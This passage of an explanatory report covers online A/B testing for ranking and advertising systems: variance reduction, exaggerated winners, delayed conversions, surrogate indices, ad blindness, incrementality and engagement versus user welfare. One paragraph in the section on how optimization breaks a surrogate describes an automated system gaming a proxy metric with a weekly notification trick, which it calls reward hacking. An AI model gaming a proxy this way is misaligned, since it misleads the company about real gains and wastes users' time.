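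Y − θ(X − average of X)

where θ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. This lowers the figures for people who already watched more than average and raises them for people who watched less. The new version cannot have affected anything that happened before the test, so the correction does not favour either arm. It multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. With a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by about half, and so does the number of people the test needs.

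Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, report cutting variance by about 50% at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. With that reduction, the click test would need 3.9 million people in each arm instead of 7.8 million. Halving the variance is equivalent to having 100% more traffic, but the gain is often much smaller. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* compares two parts of one product. In one, more than 68% of metrics gained the equivalent of at most 5% more traffic, while in the other, more than 55% gained the equivalent of over 20%.

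CUPED does not help with new users, because they have no history. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) adds that many experiments lack earlier data on the metric, or have earlier data that does not correlate with it. Lewis and Rao adjusted for past sales where they could, and their confidence intervals were still very wide.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, found that correcting both arms with a single θ more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. This can happen when the new version affects some people much more than others. Estimating a separate θ for each arm solves the problem.

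### What the tests find

Kohavi and colleagues put the median success rate of experiments at 10% across several organizations that run many experiments. They have reviewed thousands of tests and describe lifts as typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search ranking over a year and a half raised conversions by 6% in total, and the average successful test added 0.3%. It takes about 20 gains of 0.3% to reach 6%, so roughly 8% of the tests must have succeeded.

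*PageLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that arranges whole pages of results for a shopping search engine. The test ran for just over a week on more than 10 million people, with half the traffic going to the new system. Click-through rate rose by 0.14%, purchases per user by 1.01% and the total value of sales by 0.44%. On recorded Amazon data, training the model on rewards had improved one measure of ranking quality by up to 46.8%, compared with an earlier stage of the same model rather than a working search engine.

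Wang and colleagues report that the sales gain was significant at the 0.01 level. With five million people in each arm, that requires a standard deviation of spending less than about 2.7 times the average, but Lewis and Rao typically found a ratio of ten. People already searching a shop probably spend more regularly than people who see an ad, but the sales figure still deserves some caution.

A few ideas are worth far more than the rest. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) examines how a company should divide a limited number of users among many ideas. If very large successes are rare enough, the company should run a few large tests. If the distribution of true effects has very fat tails, meaning that exceptional ideas are much more common than a bell curve would predict, it should test more ideas on fewer people each. The researchers found extremely fat tails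 at Bing, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*.

Under the sample-size rule with a 2% click rate, one test that can detect a 1% lift needs as many people as 25 tests that can each detect a 5% lift. The small tests would miss most ordinary improvements, but if one idea in 25 produces a 5% lift, they would probably find it. If no idea produces more than a 0.3% lift, nearly all the apparent successes in the small tests would be luck.

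### Exaggerated winners

Companies tend to launch the changes that did best in tests, and luck disproportionately inflated the results of those changes. Suppose a test is just large enough to detect a 1% lift, but the true lift is 0.3%. The measured lift has to reach 0.7% to count as significant. This happens about 13% of the time, and when it does, the average measured lift is almost 0.9%, about three times the true one.

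Smaller tests can exaggerate effects far more. In 2023, marketing researchers reported that changing square elements of a web page to curved ones raised click-through by 55%, in a test with 919 visits. With so few visits, a lift had to be roughly 45% or more to be statistically significant, so a smaller true effect could have reached significance only if the test exaggerated it. Kohavi and colleagues compared square and rounded buttons on three other websites, with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users on each. The lifts were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. None was statistically significant, nor was the combined lift of 0.21%.

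Some changes that win an A/B test have no effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas work. Tests with 80% power will find about 80 of them. Each of the other 900 ideas has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, which adds about 22 false successes. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that about 22% of the apparent successes would then be false, even though the tests were large enough.

The most direct remedy is to run the test again on new people. Of the 80 real successes, about 64 would succeed again, but on average fewer than one of the 22 false ones would. Repeating tests uses time and users that could go to testing other ideas. Another remedy, which needs less time and fewer users, is to correct each new estimate using the results of past experiments. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to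 this method.

In the simplest version, true lifts follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation τ, which the company estimates from its past tests. If a new test has a standard error s, the best estimate of its true lift is the measured lift multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²). If τ and s are both 0.3%, a measured lift of 0.9% shrinks to 0.45%. If the distribution of true lifts has fat tails, very large results should shrink proportionally less, because they are more likely to come from a rare great idea than from extreme luck.

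### When one person's version affects another

The analysis of an A/B test normally assumes that a person's behaviour does not depend on which version other people get. Suppose a booking site has 1,000 rooms left for a holiday weekend, and all of them would sell anyway. Version B makes people book sooner, so its users get 524 rooms and the users of version A get 476. The test shows a 10% lift in bookings, but launching version B would not sell any extra rooms. This problem is called interference, and it also arises in advertising when ads in both arms draw on the same advertiser's budget.

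In a social network, an A/B test can instead underestimate the effect of launching a change to everyone. If version B encourages people to write more comments, their friends who have version A also get more to read and may spend longer in the app, which shrinks the measured difference between the versions.

Wang and colleagues assigned people by user ID, which keeps each person on one version but does not stop shoppers on different versions from competing for the same stock. Assigning whole groups, such as everyone in a city, addresses this more thoroughly because most of the people who affect each other get the same version. In a switchback test, a whole market alternates between versions, perhaps every few hours.

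Both designs need more people because people in the same city or hour share weather, prices and local events, which makes their behaviour correlated. If each group has 1,000 people and the correlation within a group is only 0.01, the variance is about 11 times as large, so the click test would need 86 million people in each arm instead of 7.8 million.

In *CUPED on Steroids*, Pankratev and Arora (2026) try to recover some of this loss by predicting each group's results from several earlier periods and the time of day. They report a sizeable improvement over ordinary CUPED but also derive a limit on how much noise any such correction can remove.

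### How quickly the gains add up

Choosing between individual items is much faster than choosing between ranking systems. If 5% of readers would click on one article and 4% on another, showing each about 7,000 times is enough to tell them apart. A busy site can do that very quickly, so its feed can adapt to a new article automatically within hours. The first article's click rate is a quarter higher than the second's, whereas two good ranking models may differ by a fraction of a percent, so a company may need a week or two to find out whether its new model is any better.

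Airbnb's 6% gain in conversions over a year and a half shows that small steps can add up. At that pace, conversions would rise by nearly half in ten years. The pace might well slow, since later improvements are often harder to find, as Netflix's modest gain from a decade of work on its recommender suggests.

The number of tests a company runs is a poor guide to the total gain from them. If a platform ran 10,000 tests in a year and 1,000 of them each raised the same metric by 0.1%, that metric would end the year at 2.7 times its starting value, which is hard to believe for a mature product. Many tests concern different pages or metrics, so their gains do not multiply together.

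Engineers also limit the pace, since they have to think of and build most changes. Software could generate many more changes to test, but at a 2% click rate, confirming each 1% gain would still take millions of people.

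## Slow outcomes and the short-run measures that stand in for them

Adding people to a test makes it more precise but doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner. While a company waits for purchases and return visits, it still has to train its models and decide what to launch, so it bases both on whatever measures are available earlier.

### Purchases that have not happened yet

The delay between a click and a purchase can range from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). A model retrained daily on the latest clicks will therefore count many future buyers as non-buyers. Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, after four days on average, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, with fewer purchases arriving each day. Only 22% of the eventual purchases arrive within a day, so the purchase rate among day-old clicks appears to be 2.2%. An advertiser that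 relied on this figure would bid about a fifth of what it should.

The company could wait a month before using any click for training, but then its model would know nothing about this month's ads. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, found a way to use recent clicks without taking them at face value. He trained two models together. One predicts p, the probability that a click will ever lead to a purchase, and the other predicts the delay. If the delay is exponential with rate λ, the probability of seeing no purchase by time t after the click is

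(1 − p) + p·e^(−λt)

The term 1 − p covers people who will never buy, and the other term covers people who will buy but have not done so yet. A purchase after delay d has probability density p·λ·e^(−λd). Training adjusts p and λ to make the recorded purchases and non-purchases as likely as possible.

A missing purchase then becomes stronger evidence that none will follow as more time passes after the click. In the example, a click with no purchase after one day still has an 8% chance of leading to one, only slightly below the original 10%. After 12 days the chance is about half a percent. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the system uses the purchase model live and discards the delay model.

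In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, a 2021 paper from Google, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues report that conversion delays differ between advertisers, change over time and often fit no standard curve. One click can also lead to several purchases. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) learned the delay curve from the data instead of assuming it was exponential, and predicted conversions better on a real dataset.

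A separate delay model also makes a system more expensive to run. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes two common alternatives. One is to wait, and the other is to train on every click immediately as a non-purchase, then add a second, positive record if a purchase follows. If 1,000 clicks lead to 100 purchases, the second method produces 1,100 records, so the apparent rate is 9.1% instead of 10%. Because the company knows how the extra records arose, it can correct for them. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, instead change the weights of the records so that purchases already recorded also count for similar ones still to come. Their method did better than the alternatives they tried, both on logged data and in live use.

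These corrections work because most purchases happen within weeks, and the company can then check its estimates. It has far fewer chances to check a prediction about who will still be using the service next year.

### Predicting a long-run outcome

Sigerson and colleagues take as their standard problem a seven-day test of a new ranking algorithm, from which a platform wants to predict the effect on daily users six months later. A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-run proxy metrics. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang developed the method, which starts from the formula

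μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of short-run measures, and X is what the company knew about a person before the test. E stands for an average, so μ is the average long-run outcome among people with the same history and short-run behaviour. The company estimates μ from older data, where Y is already known, then uses it to predict Y for everyone in the new test. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction for version B minus the average for version A.

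Past data might show that 60% of people who visited on three days in a week were still using the service six months later, compared with 70% of those who visited on five days. If version B moves 2% of users from three days a week to five, the index predicts that six-month use will rise by 0.2 percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this calculation. The comparison between A and B must be fair, which random assignment ensures. Comparability requires the relationship between S and Y to be the same in the new test as in the older data. Surrogacy, the hardest to satisfy, requires the version a person had to affect their long-run outcome only through the short-run measures, so that once we know their short-run behaviour and history, also knowing the version would not help us predict that outcome.

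Misleading headlines would violate surrogacy. If version B gets its extra visits from them, its users may visit on five days and then leave, while their chance of staying is still 70% according to the index. A permanent change to a feed is also a problem, even without deception, because it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

The index can fail even if the whole long-run effect passes through the short-run measures. People with a lot of free time visit often this week and also tend to stay for months. If free time explains most of the link between visits and retention, persuading a busy person to visit twice more will do little to keep them next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes make a surrogate index overestimate long-run effects. In the worst case, short-run engagement rises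 while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

The evidence on whether this matters in practice is mixed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. Targeting by revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Targeting by the index gave results similar to targeting by actual 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability.

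### How often the short run misleads

Most experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues summarize were not very worried about effects changing sign over time. In their experience, a change that helps in the short run usually helps in the long run too, and published accounts exaggerate the number of reversals because reversals are more interesting. Microsoft once looked for experiments in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. But this search would usually miss small reversals, because small effects seldom reach significance even once.

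The size of an effect changes much more often. When Pinterest added badges to its app, the gain in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. Other effects grow, and participants estimated that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test would show only 15% of it and a two-week test 28%. The smaller effect is also much harder to distinguish from chance.

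The experts found it hard to improve on the autosurrogate, which is the short-run version of the target metric. To predict viewing over two months, for example, a company would use viewing over two weeks, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. This works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, or when a company launches a radically different product. The experts still tended to distrust elaborate indices, because managers want to know why an index moved.

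The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, took 200 tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test arms in all, and asked whether 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63 days. They predicted each member's daily average over the 63 days as

β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

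where Y₁ is the outcome on the first day, Y₂ the outcome on the second, and so on. They estimated the weights either from the same members' behaviour before the test or from another, similar test.

The two sets of conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so a method that never found any effect would have agreed 79% of the time. The 95% figure is also slightly inconsistent with the others. About 86.5% of the two-week results were not significant, 7.5 points more than the two-month share, so the conclusions could have agreed at most about 92.5% of the time.

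For launches, Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%. For every 100 arms that qualify for launch on the two-month data, the two-week method would launch 65, plus about 17 that do not qualify. None of the mistakenly launched arms had a significantly negative two-month effect. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the first 14 days also count towards the 63-day average. The comparison also covers only two months, which is not very long.

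The shorter method may still be the better choice. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the good ideas it missed, and two-week tests could free enough capacity to run up to 300% more. Zhang and colleagues assume that the extra ideas would be as good as the old ones and take few resources to produce. If engineers can't come up with enough ideas, Netflix could not make full use of the extra capacity.

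The evidence for the workshop's general conclusion is weaker than the Netflix study's. It is mostly the judgment of people who work or have worked at the platforms, and they acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Long tests are expensive, and companies are selective about which ones they run. Teams usually stop an ordinary test early if its effect is very large in either direction. They are especially quick to stop one that looks bad, so nobody learns whether its early losses would have turned into gains.

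### When the sign changes

Most of the reversals that companies have described concern the quality of what people see. In a test that ran for more than a year, Facebook sent people only the relevant notifications. Time spent in the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

Facebook also ran the opposite kind of test, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that hold back low-quality posts. The biggest effects came from switching off the terms for clickbait and for "adsfarm" pages. After a month, the group was more active by most metrics, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years it was less active than other users. A team that tested the removal of these terms for only a month would have had good results to justify launching it.

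YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group of users kept on the old ranking. Sigerson and colleagues rely on an earlier workshop, described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), for both this case and the two-year result at Facebook. The workshop's 18 participants included people from seven large platforms, so these are partly insiders' accounts that outsiders can't check against the data.

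Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. Those users put more effort into refining their queries, which would look like higher engagement if Microsoft only counted searches. Gradually they lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

Even rare reversals could do a lot of damage. If they occurred at random, a company that launched hundreds of changes would lose a little on a few of them. But when the short-run metric repeatedly favours lower quality, the same mistake can recur whenever someone adjusts a quality term, and the losses can build up.

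### Learning to ignore ads

Showing more ads raises revenue today but may teach people to ignore ads or to leave. Running an ordinary A/B test longer does not separate these effects well, because the direct effect of the extra ads is usually much larger than the change in habits and varies with the season and other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google solved this for search ads.

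Google first ran an A/B test, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what people had learned during the test. This method gives no answer until the test is over. To follow the change as it happened, Google also picked a new group each day from people who normally saw the old version and showed them the new version for that day only. It then compared them with people who had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so a difference in clicking reflected their past experience.

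People clicked less after seeing poor ads and more after seeing good ones. The change was fast at first and then levelled off. Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-run effects from ad quality, although each data point for the model required a separate study. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures in this account.

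The music service Pandora ran an even longer experiment, from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it covered almost 35 million listeners. Pandora assigned 1% of its listeners to each of nine ad schedules, which combined three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Another 10% served as a control group. The heaviest schedule called for four times as many ads as the lightest, but its listeners heard a little more than twice as many, partly because Pandora did not always have an ad to fill the slot.

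More ads led Pandora listeners to listen for fewer hours and on fewer days, and made them more likely to stop listening altogether. Over 21 months, listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long test would have indicated. The shorter test would have shown the right direction of the effect, but a company that relied on it could easily choose too many ads. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took over a year to settle and the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

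Goli and colleagues also tested whether Pandora could have learned the same things without an experiment, from listeners who happened to hear different numbers of ads. They tried several standard statistical methods, including ones that adjust for fixed differences between listeners. These methods overstated how strongly ads reduce listening and suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions. In the experiment, more ads increased subscriptions, presumably because some people paid to get rid of them.

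This result casts doubt on surrogate indices, because companies usually estimate the link between short-run and long-run outcomes from the same sort of data. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate that link from past experiments when a company has enough of them. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers did this when they combined several metrics into a new proxy, compared it with the old one on 123 past tests, and adopted the new one.

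Even experiments can make short-run and long-run results appear linked when no version had any effect. If one arm happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its short-run and long-run results will look good. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment at random and measure the short-run effect on one half and the long-run effect on the other, so that chance differences in one half can't affect the results in the other.

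### How optimization breaks a surrogate

A surrogate that has predicted well can stop doing so once people or software try to raise it. A participant in the workshop gave a hypothetical example. A company notices that higher engagement on day 7 went with higher engagement on day 60 in its past experiments. A team then starts sending a notification every seven days, and the short-run measure goes up because people open the app on day 7 to see what the notification is.

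Suppose each 1% gain in engagement on day 7 has in the past come with a 0.5% gain on day 60. If the notification raises day-7 engagement by 4%, the surrogate predicts a lasting gain of 2%. The true gain might be zero, because the past gains came from changes that made people like the product more, while the notification only changes which day they open it. A team acting in good faith could launch such a notification by trying twenty ideas and choosing the one with the highest surrogate, and an automated system searching for ways to raise the surrogate could find the same trick. This is reward hacking of a forecast, and the company might need two months to notice it.

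Workshop participants generally thought that a surrogate index works well only for changes similar to those in the experiments behind it, so an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests. Hartog and colleagues apply this idea by comparing the first 20 days of a new experiment with past experiments at DoorDash. They use the past experiments whose effects developed most similarly to predict the effect on day 55, and they report better predictions than comparable surrogate methods produce. But the weekly notification could look just like a real improvement for the first 20 days, and if nobody had tried the trick before, no past experiment would show the difference.

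### Pinterest's longer-run rewards

A company can use a surrogate to train its ranking model as well as to judge finished tests. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Pinterest's engineers first looked for behaviour that comes before a lasting return. They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and tried to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of them reached that level.

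Saving items and exploring related ones in depth were good signs that someone would become a regular user. People who clicked more than usual were also more likely to become regular users, but the relationship was negative after the engineers adjusted for how many items each person had seen. A reward based on the raw number of clicks could therefore have favoured shallow browsing. The predictions were only moderately accurate, and the engineers acknowledge that some of the supporting evidence is observational.

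They then gave each recommendation credit for what the person did later in the session:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ the value of the one after it, and so on. Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values. The factor γ is at most 1, and a smaller γ makes later actions count for less. The ranking model predicts these rewards alongside immediate responses, and Pinterest chooses the weights so that immediate engagement does not fall. In live tests, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised the number of successful sessions (visits with at least one meaningful action) by 0.36%. Weekly users rose by about 0.1%.

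Pinterest also tried penalizing items that people opened and closed within a second without doing anything else. Overall results for its home feed improved, and it launched the penalty. Longer measurement then showed that less active users were returning less often. The engineers found that for these users even half a second could be a sign of interest, so they lowered the limit for them to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, and the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both the less active group and the more active one.

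Most of these tests lasted three to four weeks, so the gains in weekly users are themselves short-run measures of retention. If the effects grew at the pace that the workshop participants estimated for ranking changes, about half of the effect on daily users would not yet have appeared when the tests ended.

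## What clicks, conversions and time spent fail to measure

A company can measure the wrong thing no matter how long it waits for an outcome. An advertiser that counts every purchase for a year does not learn which ones its ads caused, and a social network that records every return visit does not learn whether people were glad they came back.

### Purchases that would have happened anyway

Advertisers usually count conversions by attribution, which means crediting a purchase to an ad the buyer saw or clicked beforehand. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on a campaign, attributes 100 purchases to it, and makes $20 on each. The campaign seems to have earned $2,000. But if 80 of the buyers would have bought anyway, the ads caused only 20 purchases, worth $400, and the shop lost $600. Those 20 purchases are the campaign's incremental effect.

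Optimizing for attributed purchases makes this worse, because it steers ads towards people who are already likely to buy. Consider two people who might see an ad:

| | Chance of buying without the ad | Chance with the ad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | 10% | 10.5% | 0.5 points |
| Newcomer | 1% | 3% | 2 points |

A model trained on what people did after seeing ads would predict a 10.5% chance of a sale for the regular customer and 3% for the newcomer. If a sale is worth $40, the usual bidding formula values the two impressions at $4.20 and $1.20, but the ad adds only $0.20 in the first case and $0.80 in the second. The higher bid goes to the person the ad affects less, even though both predictions are exactly right. Predicting sales more accurately would not help, because the shop needs to know how much the ad changes the chance of a sale.

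Search ads are an obvious example of ads that can draw clicks without bringing in new visitors. Someone who types a shop's name into a search engine probably already intends to visit its site, and may click the ad simply because it appears above the shop's free link. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis ran experiments on eBay's search advertising. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) cites their work as evidence that advertisers who measure without experiments can spend their money very badly.

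Gordon and colleagues tested whether good enough data could replace an experiment. They used 663 randomized ad tests run on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median test lasted 30 days and covered about 7.3 million people. For each test, they calculated the true effect by comparing the people Facebook had randomly made eligible for the ad with the control group. Then they ignored the control group and tried to estimate the effect as an ordinary advertiser would have to, by comparing eligible people who saw the ad with eligible people who did not.

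These two groups differ in many ways, so the researchers adjusted for more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's predictions of how likely the person was to convert. One method, matching, estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad and compares people whose chances were similar. Gordon had used it in a 2019 study of 15 Facebook experiments. A newer method, double machine learning, predicts both who will see the ad and who will convert, then measures the link between what the two predictions leave unexplained.

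| Median lift | Randomized test | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods greatly overestimated the effect of the ads. The error was proportionally largest for purchases, where the median estimate from matching was about thirteen times the true one. With a true lift of 5%, 105 purchases with the ads would have been 100 without them, so the shop in the example appears to have done fairly well by comparison.

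Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook decides who sees an ad in billions of auctions, partly by predicting who will respond. It does not keep all the information used in each decision, so researchers cannot fully correct for how it chose who saw the ad. Gordon and colleagues expect advertisers and outside measurement firms, which have less data, to do no better. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, and advertisers who run experiments may differ from those who don't, but neither would easily explain errors this large.

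The same confusion arises in feeds, as the Netflix study found when it separated the effect of a recommendation from viewers' existing tastes.

### Paying for the difference

A platform can instead optimize for incremental conversions. It withholds an advertiser's ads from a random group of people, uses the comparison to learn which kinds of people the ads influence, and bids according to the difference it predicts the ads will make. In the example, it would bid four times as much for the newcomer as for the regular customer.

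Some independent evidence supports this approach. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a casino that had been targeting promotions according to customers' past gambling. Researchers estimated how much each type of customer responded to a promotion, and in a field experiment, targeting based on those estimates produced more incremental profit than the alternatives.

Meta sells a version of this to advertisers under the name incremental attribution. Social Media Today reported Meta's claim that the model it introduced in the last quarter of 2025 produced 24% more incremental conversions than its standard attribution model. Meta also claimed that the product had reached an annual revenue run rate of several billion dollars seven months after launch. The 24% is Meta's own figure, and Social Media Today does not explain how Meta measured it. If the shop in the example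 got the same improvement for the same money, its 20 incremental purchases would become about 25, and it would still lose $500.

Incremental effects are also much harder to learn than conversions. Logs don't record what a buyer would have done without the ad, so the model has to learn from differences between groups. By the usual sample-size rule, telling a 10.5% purchase rate from a 10% one takes about 58,000 people in each group, for every type of customer the model distinguishes. The advertiser also loses any sales the ads would have caused in the group that doesn't see them.

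### When more use means less value

Randomized tests can show how many purchases an ad caused, but they help less in judging whether a feed is good for people. If a company compares two feeds by the time people spend on them, the test will measure the difference accurately, but it will also count time that people regret.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the company to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but the host can't tell these cases apart by watching how much the guest eats. The researchers assume the company wants to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour rather than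 greed.

In the model, a person scrolls through a series of items and has two sets of preferences. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it appears. The considered self thinks ahead, decides whether to open the app at all, and has the preferences that the researchers treat as the person's real ones. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, while it is still interested.
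- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self carry on to the next one regardless. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it would like to leave, but the person keeps scrolling until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives

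average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the considered self does not open the app. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 90%, and the company gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average number of items | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
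| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

The company sees sessions grow from 10 items to 15 but doesn't see the user's benefit fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero value. Slightly beyond that level, the user quits, and the company sees one of its most active users leave suddenly for no visible reason.

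The company could also have reached 15 items by making the content interesting for longer. With p at zero and q at 93.3%, an average session again has 15 items, but its value to the user is 7.5. Both changes would produce the same gain in an A/B test on session length.

Moreish content isn't always bad, because people often enjoy what grabs them. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is zero to 1.7 when p is 50%, and keeps rising at that rate. The user's benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 50%, and starts to fall after that. It reaches zero when p is about 90% and the average session has almost 19 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only until that benefit starts to fall, and session length doesn't show where that happens.

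The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments, including one by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. If people valued every hour as much as their behaviour suggests, giving those hours up should have made them noticeably worse off. Average happiness is a crude measure, though, and the same person may waste time on one part of a feed and benefit from another.

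### What Twitter users said they wanted

A more direct approach is to ask people about individual posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, so they were not comparing one feed with the other. They rated the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about the two political sides.

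Both sets of tweets depended on whom people had chosen to follow, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the ranking. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets and slightly better about their own. They also felt more of every emotion the researchers asked about, including happiness.

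Across all tweets, people said they wanted the ranked ones slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. That is a small gain over a simple newest-first feed, given how much data the system has about its users. For political tweets, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Ranking by engagement therefore showed people political tweets that they responded to more but said they wanted less.

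Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, mostly because it dropped tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. Some people sincerely want to see their opponents attacked, so people's stated wishes don't settle how a feed should treat politics.

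The audit captured only the first ten tweets at one moment, from participants who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. More recent work suggests that the gap persisted after Twitter changed its name and ranking model. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the X feeds of 715 US users and describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

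### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook tried to fix the problem by ranking posts on "meaningful social interactions", an engagement metric that gave more weight to exchanges between people, such as comments, than to passive viewing.

The workshop paper *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports results of the change from Facebook's internal documents. With the new ranking, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction than in a holdout group. Effects on whether people found their feed relevant, or saw the people who mattered to them, were barely significant or not at all. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months. If half of the respondents had kept the old ranking, the survey could reliably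 have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any benefit to the average user was probably very small.

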